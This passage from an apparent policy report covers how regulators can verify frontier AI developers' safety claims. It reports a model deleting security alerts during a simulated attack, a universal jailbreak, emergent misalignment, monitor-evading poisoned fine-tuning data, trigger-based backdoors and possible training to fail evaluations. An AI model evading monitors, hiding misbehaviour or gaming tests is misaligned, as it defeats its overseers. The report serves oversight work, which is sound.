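Even if every claim on the list is true, the developer's safety work may be poor. Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York's law on frontier models, argues that outside assessors should do four different jobs:

- A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what its safety framework promised.
- Capability replication checks whether its test results are accurate and not cherry-picked.
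- Adversarial testing checks whether the safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them.
- An adequacy assessment asks whether the framework would control the risks even if the developer followed it perfectly.

Checking compliance and testing safeguards can give very different answers, as GPT-5.3-Codex shows. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI tested its monitor, wrote an internal report on its safeguards and gave it to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. But Britain's AISI spent about ten hours attacking the safeguards by hand and found a "universal jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that works on many different topics. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's own testers had found six complete universal jailbreaks, which the company said it would fix but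 didn't consider a reason to delay the release. OpenAI may still have complied with its framework, which leaves the committee to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Schwab thinks that a law enforcing only compliance rewards developers for promising little, since they can be penalized only for breaking commitments they have made. She considers adequacy arguably the most important of the four assessments and the hardest, because there is no authoritative standard to compare a framework with. A regulator could still start by taking a known incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and checking what the framework would have required the developer to do beforehand.

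### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Even compliance can be hard to judge if the framework is vague. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. Within days of its release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by skipping safeguards that its own framework required for such a model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

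The rule appears in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column describes the risk from a model with High cybersecurity capability. The next lists the safeguards, including those against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But in the risk column, OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass its controls could undermine its oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy here means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

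The Midas Project relied on the safeguards column, under which a High rating was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had meant the two columns to be read together, so the safeguards were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy. It called its wording "ambiguous" and explained the intended meaning in the system card it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

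Another table in the framework requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy has a High rating in any area. This gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it shows that the company had the combination in mind. But it also fits The Midas Project's reading, in which a High cybersecurity rating is enough by itself and the second table extends the requirement to areas such as biology. That reading seems more natural, since a reader would expect a condition on a safeguard to appear beside it. Doubt about the requirement predates this dispute, though. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 summary on the forum LessWrong, listed the misalignment safeguards as a consequence of a High cybersecurity rating but added "probably".

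Under OpenAI's reading, the company complied only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said the model had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations" and internal experts had confirmed the result. A proxy evaluation measures something related to the ability. One of OpenAI's was TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no threshold for deciding when a model had it.

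The other evidence in the card is mixed. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress through tens of hours of analysis. In one simulated attack, the model's early attempts set off security alerts. It then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and finished the task. However, it solved none of the challenges in a multi-stage attack test run by the security company Irregular.

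OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two cases. It had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cybersecurity capability, but it applied the High rating because it couldn't rule this out. For autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. If it had applied the cautious rule to both, its own reading of the framework would probably have led to the same result as the Midas Project's reading. It would also have struggled to argue that it already had the safeguards, because it wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not be adequate for the required kind of report.

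The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, the Midas Project's founder said that the models responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). But those models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident doesn't settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, still described the violation only as something "some have claimed".

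By then OpenAI had changed the document that California could enforce. In May it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for complying with SB 53 and the EU's code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the old framework. The new framework sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier if it is "broadly equivalent to an expert human executing complex, sustained tasks" and can reliably evade detection. OpenAI describes most of this scheme as "exploratory" and assigns models to tiers by "holistic judgment". An outsider would find it no easier to check whether a model belongs in the second tier than to check whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The new framework also mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, while the February dispute was about internal use.

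In August OpenAI said that it was rewriting the older framework as well, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A rule that an outsider could check might read like this (the numbers are only for illustration):

> Before more than 100 employees can use a model rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI will monitor every internal session with a system that can stop the model's actions. OpenAI may skip this monitoring only if an outside evaluator has tested the same version of the model on 20 named attack scenarios and the model completed none of them without human help.

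An official could compare this with staff permissions, session logs, the model's version number and the evaluator's report. The last sentence also settles in advance what happens if evidence is missing, which was the real difficulty in February. But a precise rule may still be a bad one, because OpenAI could train the model to fail those 20 scenarios, or the model might be capable of a long attack that doesn't resemble any of them. Only an adequacy assessment would reveal either problem.

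### An invented filing

The same method works on a much shorter document. Suppose a company called Tallow files the following description of Tallow Assist, a model that answers customers of online shops:

> Tallow Assist helps customers with orders, deliveries and refunds, and follows each shop's policies. We filtered personal and harmful material out of its training data. It gave no harmful answers in 1,000 safety tests. It has no hidden objectives. We deploy the same model we tested.

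The regulator has only this text to begin with. Each sentence contains at least one claim.

| Claim | Type | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps customers and follows shop policies | Process, for what Tallow intended; rate, for how the model behaves | Design documents and training rewards; results from realistic customer conversations, including ones where helping the customer conflicts with the shop's policy |
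| Tallow filtered the training data | Origin of data and process | A list of data sources, the filtering rules, and samples from before and after filtering |
| The model gave no harmful answers in 1,000 tests | Rate | The questions, the answers and the scoring rules, plus a new set of questions that Tallow hasn't seen |
| The model has no hidden objectives | Absence | Training records, attempts to provoke the suspected behaviour, and evidence from inside the model; even all of these may leave doubt |
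| The tested model is the deployed model | Identity | A digital fingerprint of the weights from the tests and from the live service, plus the filters and instructions used in each |

The purpose sentence needs to be split because what the developer intends and what the model learns can differ, as they did with Anthropic's login tasks. For instance, if training rewarded conversations that ended quickly, the model may have learned to discourage refund requests, and the design documents would show nothing wrong.

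The sentence about the 1,000 tests leaves out who wrote the questions, who judged the answers and whether a filter was running. Tallow should be able to supply all of this in an afternoon. The official should also ask for the fingerprints early, because if the tested and deployed models differ, the test results may not apply to the one customers are using.

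## Checking the description of the training data

Tallow's filing has one sentence about training data, stating that the company filtered out personal and harmful material. Real filings are longer, but most of what the law requires in them is nearly as general. To check such a description, an official has to see the data or records about it, or infer something about the data from the model's answers.

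### What developers must describe

The European Union has the most detailed public form. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers tick a size band for each kind of content. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. One model in the middle band could therefore have up to 10,000 times as much training text as another. Providers don't have to state how much came from each source, and how much detail they must give about a source depends on its type.

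| Source of the data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its kind; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which kinds of content |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages it collected itself | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that copy web pages), dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
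| Its own users | Whether it used their data, and from which products |
| Output of other AI models | Names of models on the market; some information about any others |

A newspaper that finds its domain on the list still doesn't know which articles the provider used. For domains that aren't listed, the European Commission only recommends that providers answer rightsholders' questions. The Commission can fine a provider for a deficient summary, but it has ruled out checking whether particular works were in the training data.

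For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries in January 2026, before the Commission could enforce the duty. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and graded all five against 242 questions. The Swiss model Apertus got the best grades. Microsoft got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, partly because it answered a question about its use of public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

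Blankvoort and colleagues worked from the documents, so a well-written false summary could have scored well. Bria AI, which makes image models, got full marks for transparency on every type of data source. It had reported using only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data. The marks don't show whether that report is true, which matters far more than how well Bria filled in the form.

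California's AB 2013 covers generative AI released since 2022 and requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets. Developers must state, among other things, where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether they used synthetic data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier draft required "a description". Legislators weakened the wording after industry objections and let developers give the number of data points as a range.

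Google responded with one brief statement for all its generative products, from advertising to YouTube, saying its datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic's document was more detailed than Google's or OpenAI's, but Shen and colleagues considered none of the three specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, AB 2013, arguing that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. Developers have good reason to stay vague, because a frank disclosure could bring a copyright suit that costs far more.

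China's algorithm registry requires developers to disclose more, but not publicly. They list their datasets and sources in the private part of the filing. Officials can ask about the listed datasets, but they can't learn from the list what the datasets contain.

### China's sampling rules

For public chatbots and other generative AI, China has also set pass marks for the training data itself. They appear in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the filing procedure.

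Before collecting data, a company takes a random sample from each proposed source, such as a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not collect from that source. The term covers 29 kinds of risk, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, pornography, discrimination, and breaches of copyright or privacy. After collection, the company samples each source again and may not train on any that exceeds the same limit. It then filters all the remaining data using keywords, classifiers (models that sort content into categories), human spot checks or other methods.

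An appendix describes how to assess whether the company did all this.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Content, by hand | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | At least 96% pass |
| Content, by keyword or classifier | 10% of the data of each kind | At least 98% pass |
| The company's own source checks | 10% of the records | No use of a source that exceeded 5% |
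| Open datasets | 10% of the datasets | Compliance with the licence, or permission, for every one |
| Data the company collected | 1,000 items for collection records; 100 for forbidden material | A record for every item; nothing that others had said it must not collect |
| Purchased data | 10% of the transactions | A contract, the seller's assurances and evidence that the company reviewed them |
| Users' data | 10% of the data, or 1,000 items | A record of the user's permission for every item |

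A corpus of a billion items with a 96% pass rate could contain 40 million bad ones. At the automated check's 98% rate, it could contain 20 million, but that check only counts bad items that the keywords or the classifier can recognise.

A random sample of 4,000 items gives quite a good estimate of the overall rate, whatever the size of the corpus. The pass mark allows 160 failures. If exactly 160 items fail, the true share of bad items is probably between 3.4% and 4.6%.

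This only holds if the company can't choose among samples. Suppose 4.5% of a billion-item corpus is bad. A single random sample would pass about 7% of the time, but a company that drew ten and submitted the best would pass about half the time.

The rules for these data checks don't specify who draws the sample. The standard applies to companies and is also a reference for authorities and outside assessors, so a company preparing its self-assessment would presumably draw its own sample. The rules also don't require evidence that the sampled copy was the one used to train the model. The standard defines training data as data used directly as input for training, which implies the final version. But a company may have several versions of a dataset, and it could in good faith sample the cleaned version after training on an earlier one.

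An official could deal with both problems by having the company record a digital fingerprint of the dataset when training starts, and later choosing the item numbers at random. The official would still need assurance that the company trained the model on the fingerprinted data. Cryptographic proofs of training might eventually provide that.

The checks on licences and collection records may be harder to enforce than the pass rates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in its translation of *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) that it was unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures were, given the fierce competition and rapid release of models in China.

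### Testing a description without the data

American food labels are a discouraging precedent for disclosures that nobody routinely checks. Shen and colleagues recount that the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in juice, but an outsider with only a finished model has much weaker ways of working out what data it was trained on.

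The simplest check is to give the model the opening of a text and see whether it continues word for word. If it reproduces several distinctive pages of a novel, the developer will find it hard to claim that the novel wasn't in the training data. A failure to reproduce the text means little, because models can memorise text without readily repeating it. A match can also mislead, because the passage might have come from a review that quoted it. Shen and colleagues also cite experiments in which models completed passages verbatim that were not in the training data, by stitching together fragments. Nor can a match show whether the developer had a licence.

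Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular text was in the training set. It usually needs grey-box access because it relies on the probabilities the model assigns to words. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on than to new text. The tester therefore compares the probability of the disputed text with those of similar texts that can't have been in the training set, and calculates whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

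This test is known to be unreliable on large language models. The disputed text may have appeared only once or twice among trillions of words of training data, which has little detectable effect on the model. Formulaic text gets a high probability whether or not it was in the training data. If the comparison texts are all newer than the disputed text, the result may only reflect the model's weaker knowledge of recent events.

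Membership is also hard to define, because the training set might contain a paraphrase, a translation or a lightly edited copy of a text. Shen and colleagues consider membership inherently fuzzy and call for tests that don't depend on exact overlap. For now, a membership score might justify a request for records, but an official shouldn't treat it as proof that a filing is true or false.

Preparing the test before training can produce better evidence. A "canary" is a unique piece of text that a data owner plants so that its later appearance in a model shows where the data came from. A regulator could place canaries on web pages that forbid collection and check whether new models show signs of having been trained on them. This would directly test a developer's claim that its crawler obeys such restrictions. But it wouldn't work for existing models, and a developer's filters might remove the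 planted text.

Dates are easier to check. The EU template requires the latest month in which the provider collected training data. An official can turn off web search and ask the model for details of later events that nobody could have guessed, such as the exact vote count in a local election. If the model consistently answers correctly about events from May, but the filing gives January as the last month of collection, either the date is wrong or the filing describes a different version. Failure to answer questions about events after January wouldn't confirm the date, since a model may also answer poorly about the last few months before its cutoff.

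Court records sometimes contain information that a filing omits. In a case that authors brought against OpenAI, a US court allowed data owners to inspect training data for unauthorised use of their work. An official could compare a filing with the findings of such an inspection or with a company's statements to a court. But these records cover only the works and models in dispute, and the parties may keep much of their content confidential. An inspector who searches only for exact phrases will miss paraphrases and translations.

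Any of these methods could expose an omission, and a single unlicensed book would be enough to refute a claim like Bria's. But none of them can show that a list of sources is complete, however many searches find nothing, because the tester has to know what to look for. Questioning a model also can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data or what the developer paid the workers who labelled it. The official needs contracts, consent records and perhaps interviews to check those claims.

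Shen and colleagues describe an intermediate option, "membership access", in which an outsider submits a document and learns whether it is in the training data. They found no current law that requires it. The developer could answer falsely, but an official could test the answers by including some documents whose status is already known, such as books that the model can recite.

### Accurate descriptions and unexpected behaviour

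An accurate list of sources can still omit what the developer rewarded. The EU template would not have revealed Anthropic's faulty login tasks, because it doesn't require providers to explain how they scored the model's actions. Examples can also teach the model something nobody expected, even when the developer has described them correctly.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. "Programming examples, some with security flaws" would have been a true description of the data, but few readers would have guessed the result from it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict this result in a preregistered survey.

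A careful reviewer might at least have objected to insecure code, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied data that looks harmless. The researchers had Claude write fine-tuning examples to make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by disguising the misaligned behaviour as fiction or role-play.

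The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary data does this kind of harm, because the researchers deliberately made the game one-sided and Anthropic has defences besides the monitor. But it does weaken the inference that data is safe because it passed screening, especially when whoever prepares the data can test it against the screen first. The Chinese standard allows a company to build the classifier that checks its own data, so the company can do this. The standard's list of prohibited content also has no category for examples that look acceptable but teach a model to deceive, although a separate clause requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors.

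Random sampling is likely to miss a small amount of harmful data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which about 250 poisoned documents (documents planted to teach an unwanted behaviour) created a backdoor in models of various sizes, regardless of how much clean data was used alongside them. If a corpus of a billion items contained 250 such documents, a random sample of 4,000 items would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

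Their own experiments suggest that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective, contrary to a common assumption. In one, the unwanted behaviour was answering in German, which is harmless. The poisoned examples were lists of numbers containing no German, written by a model instructed to answer in German. Each request for a list included a particular name. A small model trained only on these examples never answered in German. When the researchers added 20 times as many ordinary lists, from requests without that name, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name and never otherwise. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

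Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data works by contrast. In the poisoned examples the name and the number task always appear together, so these examples do little to teach the model to connect German with the name. The clean examples show the same task without the name or the hidden influence of German, which makes the name the better explanation for that influence. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect in this experiment.

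They found a smaller effect with misaligned behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for its tasks under a special instruction. Training on these examples alone raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 4.3% to 6.7%. When clean examples made up 80% of the training set, the rate was 15.7%, while under an ordinary instruction it stayed at about 4.5%. A checker would therefore have found little wrong by training a model on the poisoned examples alone, or by testing the finished model only with ordinary instructions.

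In the language experiments, the researchers fine-tuned two small models on data they had constructed, so the effect may be weaker or absent in the pretraining of a large commercial model. But it is directly relevant to how regulators check data, because the Chinese standard has companies assess each source separately and the EU template doesn't require a provider to state the proportions in which it combined its sources. In the German experiment, which kept the size of the training set constant, the behaviour was most common when 30% of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

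An official with access to the data should therefore ask for those proportions and sample the combined training set as well as its parts. But a reviewer who read every example in the German experiment would have seen only lists of numbers and requests for them. Finding the behaviour required questioning the trained model using the right name.

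## Checking the reported safety test results

Tallow reported that its model gave no harmful answers in 1,000 safety tests. A real filing may contain dozens of figures like this. An official can't interpret any of them without knowing how the developer ran the test, and developers often leave that out.

### What developers should disclose about a test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed checklists, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It draws on advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Most of its items would suit any safety test, and the table lists those an official is most likely to need. The last row goes somewhat further than STREAM, which mainly concerns tests that the developer does report.

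| What the developer should disclose | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version tested, and whether it is the version on sale | An earlier version may have weaker abilities |
| Which safeguards were on | A filter can hide what the model would do once someone gets round it |
| Prompts and sampling settings, including how many tries counted as one | A reader may take the best of five answers for a typical one |
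| Elicitation: tools, computing time, fine-tuning and staff hours | A low score may only mean that nobody tried very hard |
| Who or what graded the answers, and how often human experts agreed | A lenient grader finds few harmful answers |
| Number of runs, and the margin of error | One lucky run can look like a reliable result |
| Versions and tests that the developer left out | The developer may have reported the best of many results |

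Which omission matters most depends on the result the developer would prefer. If the test measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests, leaving a filter on improves the score. If it measures dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, and a developer can get one by putting little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said the framework had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked such abilities. Karnofsky didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

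The format of a test can also hide an ability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI had asked the models to choose one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, which created the test, later asked them to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format had probably reached a ceiling. SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored any advice, but a reader of that report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

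Reed and colleagues compared the o3 report with Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, yet there were seven STREAM criteria that none met. None included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a description of what result would have changed the developer's mind. Google also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

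Developers often omit basic test settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and the developers never did. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. These figures cover tests of all kinds, so the figures for safety tests alone could differ.

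Good disclosure can be short. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio explained in three sentences that it had tested two pre-release versions between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the filter for biological content off. An official would still have to ask how those versions differ from the released one. Anthropic avoided this question with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by running its final round of safety tests on the version it released, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

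Governments have begun to publish guidance too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to record every change they make to the prompts, why they made it and how it affected the results. It also advises testers who use an AI model as the grader to compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. But it doesn't cover tests of safeguards or of how a model tends to behave, which an official would need to check Tallow's claim.

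A test can be fully disclosed and still be irrelevant. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should also have to publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests. A developer who infers from a low score that a model is safe assumes that it has thought of all the serious threats, that a model that fails the test can't do the dangerous thing, and that its elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could sometimes justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because experts can estimate what a criminal would try. They see no way yet to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a route that no human tester considered. They think development should be halted when a developer can't justify its assumptions. A regulator without the power to halt development could still ask for a list of the assumptions, since an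 official can question a written assumption much more easily than an unstated one.

### What zero failures in 1,000 tests shows

Suppose Tallow discloses everything in the table, and its 1,000 tests turn out to be 1,000 different questions with a reliable grader. The model may still fail sometimes. If it fails each question with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n questions is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

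(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For Tallow, the bound is 3 failures per 1,000 uses. At a million uses a day, that would be 3,000 harmful answers. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't show that it is. To bring the bound down to one harmful answer a day, Tallow would need about three million tests without a failure.

With one failure in the 1,000 tests, the bound rises to about 4.7 per 1,000. Tallow could therefore make its reported result look considerably better by deciding that the question the model failed was badly worded and dropping it. The official should ask Tallow for a list of every question it removed and when it removed each one.

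The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If Tallow wrote ten questions and reworded each of them 100 times, and the model responds to all versions of a question alike, the 1,000 results contain no more information than ten would. The upper bound is then about 26%. Even with 1,000 independent questions, the bound doubles from 3 to 6 per 1,000 if the grader misses half of all harmful answers.

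Real requests also differ from test questions. Most customers of an online shop ask where their parcel is, and the model is unlikely to give a harmful answer. If only 1% of a million daily requests resemble Tallow's test questions, the bound for those requests is 30 failures a day, and the test provides no evidence about the other 99%. A few users will try much harder than the testers did to get a harmful answer. Britain's AISI took about ten hours to find its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex, and a single test question doesn't represent that much effort.

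In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set even when it is unclear which would do better on the wider population. A developer that gives a margin of error in a filing should specify which kind of accuracy it applies to.

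Margins of error are especially important near a threshold. According to Gallagher, xAI's safety framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49%. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score of 49% would be compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 52%, so it couldn't show that a model was under the limit.

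Refuting a claim takes much less work than confirming it. If Tallow's true failure rate is no higher than 3 in 1,000, then 1,000 new questions of the same kind should produce about three failures or fewer. Ten or more failures would happen only about once in 900 attempts, so an official who found ten could be fairly sure that the original test was flawed or the model had changed.

### Passing China's output tests by luck

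China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration, sets a pass mark for a model's answers as well as for its training data. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random for a check in which people grade the answers, and at least 1,000 for a check by keyword lists or classifiers. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

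The assessor also draws at least 300 questions from each of two smaller banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions from one bank and no more than 5% from the other, which contains sensitive but legitimate questions on subjects such as history and religion, so a model that refuses everything fails. The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing, so a company shouldn't be able to pass by filtering out bad answers.

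A model slightly below the 90% mark can pass by luck. The table shows the chance of this happening in a single check of 1,000 questions with perfect grading.

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one draw | Chance of passing at least one of ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | about a quarter |
| 89% | 17% | 84% |
| 90% | 53% | over 99% |
| 92% | 99% | over 99% |

These figures assume that each answer is independent and that the bank is much larger than the sample. If the bank holds 2,000 questions and the model always answers each one the same way, a draw of 1,000 includes half the bank, so scores vary less between draws. The 88% model would then pass a single draw about 0.4% of the time and at least one of ten draws about 4% of the time. But a company can more easily train the model on all the questions in a small bank. The standard recommends optimising a model with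 a bank of risk questions and then retesting, and the rules for the output test don't require a separate bank for the final test.

Requiring a company to pass both checks makes it less likely to pass by luck, but only if the checks use separate draws and the automated grader is about as strict as the human graders. The rules don't specify either condition. They also don't require the company to report how many draws it made, which would be the simplest protection against repeated attempts. For stronger protection, an official could choose the question numbers, as with the training data.

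The overall pass rate can also hide a serious weakness. For most types of risk, the bank must contain at least 50 questions. A model could fail all 50 questions on promoting terrorism and still score 97.5% on a bank of 2,000 if it answered everything else acceptably. An official should ask for the results by type of risk.

If developers train their models on a test's question bank, using new questions partly solves the problem. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data it keeps from developers, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But secret questions don't help if the developer submits a special version of the model for the test.

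### Meta's private versions of Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer. A statistical method turns these votes into a score for each model. The votes measure popularity, not safety, but a developer could exploit a safety test in the same way it could exploit this ranking.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues scraped about 5,800 contests from the Arena between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their developers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. The Arena allowed a few companies to test many versions privately and publish only the best result.

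Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by submitting two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about plus or minus 20 points, so a 17-point difference is what chance would produce. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the Arena, but they disclosed this. Anyone allowed to submit two copies of a model could repeat the experiment.

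The version ranked on the Arena could also differ from the one available to the public. In April 2025, Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score from an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, rather than from the version it released. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, and outsiders who compared the two versions noticed that they behaved differently.

An official can guard against this by requiring the developer to list every version it tested, with all the scores, and by rerunning the test on the version on sale. Singh and colleagues recommend something similar for the Arena, banning companies from withdrawing scores and limiting them to perhaps three private versions at a time. The developer could leave versions off its list, but whoever ran the test would often have records of them.

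### Gemini Deep Think and the previous model's tests

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. It scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google documented its ability tests in some detail. For example, *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) states that for a set of chemistry olympiad problems, Google used eight runs and had another Gemini model grade the answers, and that independent experts confirmed the answers reached gold-medal level. But Google published no new safety results with the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, asked publicly whether he had missed the system card.

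In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. Gallagher recounts that a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. In a follow-up, Google said it had also run additional safety tests and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google still maintained its framework hadn't required these tests, but said it would share them shortly.

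A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, describes the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" that made Deep Think's recent results possible. Gallagher concludes that people appear to have used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluations.

That seems the most natural reading, although Google's phrase doesn't prove that the two releases had identical weights. The additional tests may have been adequate, but nobody outside Google could tell. The ARC-AGI-2 score alone didn't show whether the model was new either, because part of the jump could have come from Deep Think's longer reasoning.

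Relying on an earlier model's tests can be reasonable when little has changed. OpenAI did this for the monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex and said so in its system card. An official could accept this if the developer gives the version number of the model behind each result and of the model in the live service, and explains why the differences don't matter. If the score on any demanding test has more than doubled, the official should ask the developer to rerun at least a few of the risk tests. One email from Google with the correct version numbers would also have cleared up the confusion over Deep Think.

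### Volkswagen's defeat device

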